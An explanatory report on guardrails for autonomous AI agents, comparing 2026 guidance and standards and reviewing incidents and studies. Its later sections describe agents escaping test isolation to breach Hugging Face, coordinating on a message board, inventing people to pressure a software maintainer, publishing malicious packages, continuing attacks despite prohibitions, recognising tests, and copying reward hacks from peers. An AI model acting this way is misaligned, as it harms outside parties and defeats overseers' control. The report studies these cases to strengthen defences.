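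Automatic guardrails can also be too broad. After one bad rollback, the agent might write a rule against all rollbacks during payment failures, and the next bad release would then stay in place. An engineer at the shop should review each proposed rule in the morning and add the sound ones to the gateway, where enforcement no longer depends on the model's judgement. Abandoning the task after an incident also works poorly for outages because the checkout would still be down, so the shop would have to add a step that calls the engineer.

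### Ten practices for uninstructed actions

In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance for incidents in which an agent breaks its limits without anyone telling it to. They did so after AI companies' test agents had broken into real organisations' systems that summer. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the US government's preferred term for AI. NSA is the National Security Agency. The ten practices are voluntary:

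| Stage | Practice | What it could mean at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Narrow permissions, a gateway and a stop mechanism |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Rehearse a wrong rollback |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Alert the engineer if the agent tries an unfamiliar tool |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Test those alerts and keep them out of the agent's reach |
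| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Save the logs and the text the agent read |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Block the agent at the gateway and reverse its changes |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Fix the gap and check the agent's memory first |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell customers whose payments went wrong |
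| Report | 9. Notify government | Report a serious case |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish an account that other companies can learn from |

Much of the first practice resembles controls that others propose for agents in companies, such as least privilege, a list of permitted network addresses and a way to block or terminate the agent quickly. The agencies also advise designing security to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. The second practice includes drills, criteria for scoring an incident's severity and a channel for outsiders to report harm. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, notes that the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor agents. The agencies also ask executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

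*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its practices especially concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The document says they "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. The shop is therefore not the main audience, though NSA (2026) encourages every organisation that uses the technology to adopt the practices.

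The agencies call an event a "control incident" when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise a policy, control or security measure. The PocketOS incident would probably qualify, because the agent used a credential from outside its task. The shop's wrong rollback would not, because the rules allowed it. Actions caused by prompt injection don't count either, because the attacker supplied the instruction. Actions prompted by a false log entry are harder to classify, because the entry contains no instruction.

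NSA's own announcement describes control incidents differently, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. That wording might cover the wrong rollback but not an agent that escaped its limits without affecting anything outside. Companies need one definition if their incident reports are to be comparable. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but didn't. Counting near-misses would help a company find weak controls before they cause damage.

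Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves people and companies harmed by an agent "dangerously exposed". The practices mention outsiders in the reporting channel and in the advice to coordinate with affected parties, but most concern the operator's own systems. Because the practices are voluntary, they give victims no right to a warning, compensation or a copy of the logs.

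That matters because the operator holds most of the evidence. A company whose server an agent has broken into may see only requests from an unfamiliar address. The company can't use the operator's reporting channel until it knows who the operator is. The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list would not have known that an agent was involved.

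## What do the published standards require, and whom do they bind?

The ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) are voluntary, and so is nearly everything else that governments and standards bodies have written about agents. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight but probably doesn't apply to an agent that repairs an online shop. Most of the documents recommend similar controls, and differ more in who has to follow them and whether anyone could check compliance.

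### Seven documents side by side

Two government guides deal specifically with agents. Six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, published one in May 2026 for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. Singapore's IMDA published the other in January 2026 and revised it in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The Singapore framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, including agents bought from someone else.

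OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It lists risks and suggests protections for each. The first three risks are attackers redirecting an agent's goal, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privileges, and the last is rogue agents.

Two formal standards cover AI systems in general. ETSI, a European standards body, based EN 304 223 on a British government code of practice for AI security. ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes how a company should manage its AI. ISO's vocabulary standard for AI does define an agent, but the definition is so broad that it might include a thermostat.

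The Model Context Protocol is a technical specification. Anthropic created it and in December 2025 handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation.

| Document | Issuer and date | Legal force | Permissions | Tool calls | Escalation | Logging | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
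| Model framework for agentic AI | IMDA, January 2026, revised May | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, December 2025 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| AI Act | European Union, 2024 | Law, with strict duties for high-risk systems | No | No | As human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, December 2025 | None | Yes | Not specifically | As human oversight | Yes | Yes |
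| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | None | Left to the company | No | Left to the company | Yes | Yes |
| Model Context Protocol | Agentic AI Foundation; first version 2024, revised July 2026 | None | Partly | Yes | Optional | Partly | No |

A "yes" means only that the document deals with the subject. The Five Eyes guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, while the AI Act covers human oversight in one article.

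### A legal duty with a narrow reach

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar control. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A company that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

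The Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so an agent could act alone if somebody could watch and stop it, though an engineer who is asleep probably couldn't do either.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

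The shop's agent is probably not high-risk under the Act. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, but a shop's checkout is not critical infrastructure. The list also includes AI that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A workflow agent that assigns tickets according to how quickly each engineer closed earlier ones might therefore be high-risk, even though an agent that could take the whole checkout offline probably is not. The Act mainly protects people's safety and fundamental rights, so it is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do to a company's systems.

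Older rules that never mention agents bind the shop more tightly. If its agent exposed customers' personal data, EU data protection law would generally give the shop 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the exposure was unlikely to harm anyone. Card companies also require merchants, by contract, to follow PCI DSS, a security standard that limits access to card data to those who need it and requires logs of that access. These rules cover software accounts as well as people.

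Voluntary guidance can become binding in the same way. A bank could make a supplier promise to follow the Five Eyes guidance, and could then bring a claim if the supplier didn't. A court might also consider published guidance when deciding whether a company was careless. The agencies accept no liability for losses that result from relying on their guidance.

### Low-risk tasks and live repairs

Guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners says organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Microsoft and AWS sell agents that repair production systems. As of June 2026, new incident plans for Azure SRE Agent still let the agent make changes without approval by default.

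Taken literally, the advice excludes even an agent that only investigates, because the shop's logs contain customers' data and reading them is therefore a sensitive task. It would also exclude a read-only AWS agent at most companies.

The agencies are not entirely consistent about whether agents should do only low-risk tasks. Their introduction sets that limit, but their conclusion advises companies to deploy agents gradually, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that other tasks may follow. Their rule that a person should approve system resets also implies that agents may propose them. The limit is probably meant for now, since the agencies tie their caution to the immaturity of today's standards and tests. But they don't specify what would have to improve before an agent could do more.

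Their advice on classifying actions also doesn't specify where "low-risk" ends, so each company decides for itself. The shop could call its rollback low-risk because an engineer can reverse it in five minutes, while a hospital might decide that the same command is not low-risk.

IMDA instead asks companies to weigh the risks of each use against its benefits, reduce those risks and decide whether they can accept what remains. One of its case studies is an example from IT operations. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, replaced its own ServiceNow system with a ticketing agent. It scored each type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

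| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose and propose a repair for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

A rollback is a production deployment, so under Dayos's rules the shop's agent couldn't roll back the checkout. Dayos, which sells agents, is as cautious on this point as the Five Eyes agencies, although it says it will reconsider some actions in the top tier as safeguards improve.

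The lowest tier is harder to defend. Dayos treats this tier's actions as fully reversible, but withdrawing access from the wrong person doesn't undo what they have already read. The user's confirmation offers little protection either, because an impostor who requests a colleague's password reset will also confirm it. Dayos has a reviewer audit a sample of these tickets every two weeks, but the audit would find the mistake only after the impostor had logged in. The line between an access request in tier 1 and a change to permissions in tier 3 also needs a precise definition.

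Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rate for any tier, so the case shows how a company can sort its tickets but not how well the sorting works.

In another of IMDA's cases, the drug company MSD confines each outside supplier's agent to that supplier's own product by default. MSD also plans to enforce rules at a gateway before it allows the highest levels of autonomy. Confining agents to their own products would have prevented the incident with the shop's Jira ticket, in which one company's agent got another company's agent to cancel orders. It would also rule out much of what vendors now advertise, such as AWS's agent making changes in GitHub and ServiceNow.

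### Agreement on controls, with some exceptions

The two government guides agree on most of the controls. Both recommend separate identities for agents, least privilege and logs, and both say people should decide in advance where an agent has to stop for approval. Neither relies on prompts alone. IMDA prefers limits that work the same way every time, such as an access control that makes a tool impossible to call, and the Five Eyes agencies want some constraints that agents can't override.

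The standards differ on whether one agent may pass authority to another. IMDA's general rule is that an agent's authorisation should not be transferable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept delegation if it expires and there is a record of who granted what. The shop's arrangement for its log agent could satisfy both, because the first agent never hands over its own token. A stricter reading of IMDA's rule would forbid the second agent from acting at all.

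The agencies also recommend scoring each agent's trustworthiness and lowering the score when it behaves unusually. Such scoring is hard to reconcile with IMDA's preference for fixed limits. It would also do little against a planted log entry, since an agent with no past errors can still accept a false diagnosis, and a rollback during an outage doesn't look unusual. A falling score could help operators decide when to reduce an agent's access, but a high score is a weak reason to extend it.

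The standards differ on human review mostly in emphasis. IMDA states that continuous oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale, and concentrates on choosing a few checkpoints and measuring whether reviewers pay attention. The Five Eyes agencies want approval before any high-impact action, but list few ways to check whether that approval works. The AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be effective, but sets no minimum. If reviewers caught as few dangerous requests as Anthropic's testers did, a regulator would have no threshold for deciding whether the oversight was effective.

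The Model Context Protocol standardises how requests are sent but leaves most of these questions open. A company can follow it fully and still let its agent delete anything.

### The American programme

NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates private standards work in the United States, the initiative consists of industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised guidelines and other results in the following months.

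NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* doesn't regulate anyone. NIST brings companies together, looks for gaps in existing standards and encourages industry to fill them. The aims listed on the initiative's page include secure agents that work smoothly together and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Vendors know their products best, so their involvement should make the standards more practical, but it also gives them a say in how strict the standards are.

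NIST's control overlays could matter more to companies that sell to the government. US federal agencies must protect their systems with controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and an overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular kind of system. For example, the catalogue already requires least privilege, and an overlay for agents might also require an agent's credentials to expire when its task ends.

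NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and, in January 2026, an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers systems such as spam filters that score or classify things. As of its last update on 20 October 2026, which announced a new name for the project, the page listed no draft of either agent overlay.

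The delay matters because the catalogue, unlike the other documents, has a companion volume that tells assessors how to examine and test each control. Cloud companies that sell to federal agencies already go through assessments based on it under the FedRAMP programme. If NIST finished the agent overlays and the government required their use, vendors such as AWS and Microsoft would have a strong commercial reason to comply, and other customers would probably benefit from the same controls.

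NIST has published other work on agents in the meantime:

- A report on a May workshop about AI incidents, which drew more than 400 people. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) bulletin, future work includes updating the institute's general guide to incident response.
- A draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November. Comments close on 18 December.
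- A draft of a new general risk management framework, the successor to its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, which NIST (2026) announced on 9 December.

The vocabulary could help where vendors use the same words to mean different things, though it covers attacks and not terms such as "approval". None of this work gives a company a finished set of controls for its agents.

It is also unclear who will direct the programme, which belongs to a centre within NIST that tests AI models and works on standards. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October, citing the news site The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately comment.

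### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

Many of these American documents have new names. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change the same day.

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that "SI" means whatever US law already defines as AI. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

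| Before the order | Since the order |
|---|---|
| AI agent | SI agent |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at NIST | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Artificial Intelligence Security Center, at NSA | Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) |
| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) |
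| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (draft) |

The new term is confusing because AI developers already use "superintelligence", typically to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In a NIST document, "super intelligence" now includes a program that sorts help desk tickets, so a reader could easily assume that the document concerns only the most powerful models and ignore advice that applies to their own company.

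The change also makes documents harder to find and compare. NIST has not altered its earlier publications, so a search for either term alone will miss some documents. Giella reports that some federal agencies still use "AI". NSA and CISA helped write both the Five Eyes guidance in May, which refers to "AI agents", and the October practices, which use "SI agents" for the same kind of system.

### Could an outsider check?

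An outsider can check a company's claim that it follows a guideline only if the requirements are precise enough to tell when the company has broken them. Each of the seven documents contains some requirements that a tester could check and others where compliance is a matter of opinion.

| Document | What a tester could check | What a tester could hardly check |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Whether the agent's credentials can change the logs | Whether the company has built enough "AI literacy" |
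| Singapore's framework | Whether a user can give an agent access that the user lacks | Whether the remaining risk is tolerable |
| OWASP's Top 10 | Whether staged versions of the ten risks succeed | Whether a new attack would succeed |
| AI Act | Whether the stop control works and the logs go back six months | Whether the overseer would notice a mistake |
| EN 304 223 | Whether the system has permissions it never uses | Whether human oversight is good enough |
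| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company assessed its risks and kept records | Whether a particular agent's limits hold |
| Model Context Protocol | Whether a server rejects a badly formed request | Whether an action that it carries out is wise |

The wording of a recommendation affects how easily an auditor can test it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping agents in environments "with no write access to logs". A tester can check this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to change an entry. The agencies also recommend "comprehensive logs", but two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company has them. If the shop's log showed the rollback but not the log entries that the agent had read, one auditor might pass it and the other fail it.

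The guideline has more than 100 recommendations, but the agencies don't set a minimum that a company must meet before it can claim to follow them. A vendor could adopt the 30 easiest and advertise that its product "aligns with" the guidance, so a buyer should ask which recommendations the vendor has not adopted.

The agencies write that weaknesses in current testing methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". That is probably true of an agent's behaviour as a whole, since nobody can test every outage and every planted log entry, but it is too pessimistic about individual limits. IMDA's case study on OpenClaw, the program that Andrew Bird used to book his gym class, advises companies to attempt forbidden actions before deployment and confirm that the system blocks them.

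All of these checks need the company's cooperation, because an outsider has no right to log in to its systems. Under the AI Act, however, regulators will be able to demand documents and logs for high-risk systems, and to fine companies that break the rules up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For everyone else, access depends on a contract, so large customers can insist on tests that a small shop could not get from AWS or Microsoft.

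### What a certificate covers

The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA do not certify products against their guidance, and OWASP does not certify agents against its Top 10. A vendor's claim to be "OWASP compliant" is therefore based on its own assessment or that of a consultant it hired.

An independent auditor can certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001 after examining how it manages its AI, including how it assesses risks, assigns responsibility and handles problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year. AWS and Anthropic both hold one. The standard includes 38 suggested controls, and a company may leave some out if it explains why.

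This certificate covers the company's management of AI within a stated scope, which may exclude some of its products. It doesn't show that an agent can't delete a storage volume, because a well-run company could assess that risk, accept it, record its reasons and pass the audit. The certificate still has some value, because a company that records its decisions is easier to hold to them after an accident.

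The AI Act will require providers to assess high-risk systems before selling them. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including allocating work, providers may do this without an outside auditor. They then declare that the system complies and add the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. A buyer could easily mistake the mark for proof of an independent test.

The closest thing to a certificate for agents is AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance against agents' mistakes. Certification combines an audit of the vendor's controls with technical tests of the agent, which testers repeat at least every quarter. Frequent testing suits products that change every few weeks much better than annual testing does. The link with insurance is an advantage if the insurer pays for accidents that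 the tests should have prevented, but the start-up also earns more when more vendors pass. The tests would be far more useful to the shop if vendors published the results, including which forbidden actions the testers had tried to provoke in an agent that could restart and roll back live systems.

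## Do the same guardrails hold as agents become more autonomous?

Test results describe an agent as it was when tested. A few months later, the same agent may have a stronger model, longer tasks and a hundred copies working beside it. Whether a guardrail still works after these changes depends on what it relies on. Nearly every guardrail in use relies on a technical boundary having no gaps, the model following instructions, or a person paying attention.

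### What each control relies on

| Relies on | Examples | Strain from longer tasks | Strain from greater skill | Strain from more agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boundary without gaps | Narrow tokens, gateway rules, sandboxes | More time to come across a gap | The agent can use gaps that earlier models couldn't | One agent's discovery can help all the others |
| The model's willingness | Prompts, training | Early instructions get lost or shortened | Forbidden routes become feasible | Agents copy one another |
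| A person's attention | Approvals, alerts, log reviews | Records become too long to read | Harmful steps look more reasonable | Requests outnumber the people who can read them |

At the shop, the gateway blocks a second rollback however capable the agent is, provided the agent has no other way to reach the deployment system. The advice to try a restart first works only if the model follows it. A rollback after a database change needs an engineer's approval, which is a safeguard only if the engineer is alert enough to read the request.

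Approval classifiers, such as the one in Claude Code, belong partly in two rows because the agent can't switch them off, but their decisions still depend on a language model's judgement.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, two AI companies and a government institute published accounts of agents that acted against real systems without permission. Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking so they can measure what the model can do.

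The most serious case was OpenAI's. In July, its agents escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this, largely to find answers to its test questions. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but the agents used previously unknown flaws. They also shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, although they were supposed to work separately.

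The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, and none of the agents tried to break into AISI's own systems. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

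In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in its own tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted records there. Like the PocketOS agent, it was working on the wrong system, but it had recognised the company was real and assumed attacking it was part of the exercise.

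The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) are milder but closer to ordinary work. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data on websites, got past limits in its own tool for fetching pages, and submitted a sensitive form. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a local police department. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

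| Case | Limit in place | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Tested isolation from the internet | The agents broke the boundary |
| AISI | None on internet use; AISI had opened it deliberately | Access was wider than the authority AISI meant to give |
| Anthropic, September | None; the intended isolation was missing | Access was wider than anyone intended |
| Anthropic, October | Restrictions on some websites and on one of the agent's tools | Agents got past some limits, and elsewhere misused access they had |

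Only OpenAI's case shows agents defeating strong isolation that engineers had tested. Anthropic believes its four September incidents would not have happened if such isolation had been in place. Most of this evidence therefore supports the ordinary advice about access and gives little reason to think agents can defeat every boundary.

OpenAI's case still shows the risk of relying on a single boundary. The agents escaped through a shared service that OpenAI had let them use to install software. The shop's gateway is also a shared service that every agent can reach, and it provides access to the deployment system. A flaw in the gateway would let a skilled agent reach everything behind it. The shop needs a limit that would still hold in that case, such as credentials that don't have permission to delete storage volumes.

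These rates don't apply to companies' normal use, because the tests removed protections that customers usually have. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure on the same test, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But some of the October cases came from Anthropic's internal use, and the accidents at Replit and PocketOS happened in everyday work.

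### When the control is the model's cooperation

Instructions become less reliable during long tasks because an agent that works for hours fills its context window, and the program running it then replaces the earlier text with a summary. A limit that a person stated at the start may remain only as a line in that summary.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers used such summaries to test how much Mythos 5 had to be told before it stopped. They recreated the attack on the software maintainer with simulated tools, then added facts to the agent's summary. Even after 16 additions showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 samples.

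The explicit instruction therefore worked in 88% of samples, while the facts alone had no effect. This is a good reason to write prohibitions out in full, but a 12% failure rate is far too high to rely on them to protect anything the shop must not lose, such as a storage volume. The researchers note that operators usually put such limits in the main instructions, where a model might follow them more reliably.

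Asking an agent whether its plan is acceptable is also a weak check. Järviniemi and colleagues asked seven models directly about the same situation. Six of them frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people.

Skill changes how much a model's reluctance matters. In 100 other simulated scenarios, AISI counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

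| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, which a more capable model might overcome. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mainly that the attack was out of scope or harmful, which should still apply when a model is more capable.

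Newer Anthropic models look much safer in the table than Mythos 5, but they also more often recognised that they were in a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do on a live system, because it usually concluded that its tool results were fake.

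Anthropic's sandbox tests are closer to the shop's work because they cover software engineering, data work and operations. Agents could complete each task only by probing or crossing a simulated boundary. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older and less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%, so more capable models aren't necessarily more likely to try.

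Impossible tasks also played a large part in the real incidents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some AISI agents had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible to solve legitimately. Each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

When the payment company is at fault, the shop's agent has an impossible task, because no change to the checkout will restore payments. An agent told only to restore them has a reason to keep trying riskier repairs. It needs a permitted way to fail, such as telling the engineer that the fault lies elsewhere. If it keeps trying anyway, the shop's circuit breaker stops it. OpenAI now also rewards models in training for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

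### Sixty-seven hours of review a day

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each agent makes 40 risky requests a day, and a person needs one minute to judge each request:

*100 agents × 40 requests × 1 minute = 4,000 minutes ≈ 67 hours a day*

That is more than eight people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks, each judging 480 requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the company gets four harmful requests a day. If approval fatigue left the reviewers with a 5% refusal rate, like Anthropic's most heavily prompted testers, they would approve 19 of the 20 harmful requests that arrive every five days.

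Hiring more reviewers would shorten each person's queue, but the total number of requests would still grow with every new agent. Reducing the requests from each agent works better. If the company settled most cases in advance with fixed rules, and each agent asked only once a day, reviewing the requests would take 100 minutes. A person could then spend ten minutes on a difficult request.

Reading records afterwards is no easier. After missing some records in its first search for incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to read. One person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to read the selected transcripts at a minute each.

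People also have to recognise what a warning means. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused but didn't realise that the agents were communicating. The company didn't connect its own agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July. The people who could have stopped the test didn't have all of this information.

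OpenAI has since set a 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts. Responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within that time that the alert is false. Thirty minutes would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the intrusion took days, but far too slow for a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

AISI's case shows human attention working under favourable conditions. Its staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, though the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was a careful reviewer with one suspicious change to judge, rather than hundreds of requests in a day. AISI still considers the margin narrow in several cases because it depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

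### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents could check one another when people can't keep up. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can see one another's work.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code designed only to get past the faulty test. In the first experiment, agents worked alone and 7% of them cheated. In later experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

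After seeing one teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of agents cheated. Among those whose record contained only honest work, 4% did. The effect varied by model:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated after one accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The spread of cheating is therefore not inevitable, although Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

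Vaid suggests that agents may copy the cheat because they take the label as permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that works. The results support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, so the method must matter too.

The experiment with an AI reviewer is the most relevant to agents that approve one another's work. The reviewer read the submitted code and let through only one of 172 cheats, which made it an excellent control by the usual measure. Rejection kept the cheats from counting, but other agents still learned from them. Fifty-nine of 172 workers cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled "rejected".

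A company should therefore keep rejected work out of the records that other agents read. Handing the work to a new agent may also help. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the rate for an empty record.

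Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but it stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings have to come before the first bad approval to do much good. In smaller teams that were warned, 82% of agents still cheated when the system had labelled a cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

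All these tasks were programming problems with one fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures may not apply to tickets or outages. But an alert that clears after a restart is similar to the faulty test, because the incident can be marked resolved even if the fault remains. If the shop's agent reads past incidents, every later agent could learn from one such entry to restart the checkout and close the alert.

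OpenAI's incident included an even plainer case of one agent wrongly approving another's actions. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it reasoned that this was unauthorised. Another agent, which had no authority to approve it, then wrote "GO" on the message board, and the first agent treated that as authorisation and continued. A gateway can prevent this by accepting approvals only from identities on a fixed list and checking each approval as it would check a token.

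Agents can still be useful reviewers if, like the model that checks the shop's soft rules, they can only make a decision stricter.

### Slow down, automate or replace

Proposals for dealing with more capable agents take three broad positions, and each has some of the evidence on its side.

Agents should gain autonomy only as fast as well-founded confidence grows that the controls work. The Five Eyes agencies recommend gradual deployment for this reason, and Anthropic argues that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities. The incidents support this approach. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't indicate that Mythos 5 would misbehave as severely as it did.

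Tests of a model's behaviour provide less assurance as models get better at recognising tests. A company that waits for proof that an agent is trustworthy may wait forever or accept a good score that means little. Tests of a boundary are much less affected by this problem. If a tester holding the agent's credentials can't delete a volume, the agent can't do it with those credentials either, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. This kind of assurance can grow, and AISI (2026) now asks for it in its own work, where test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

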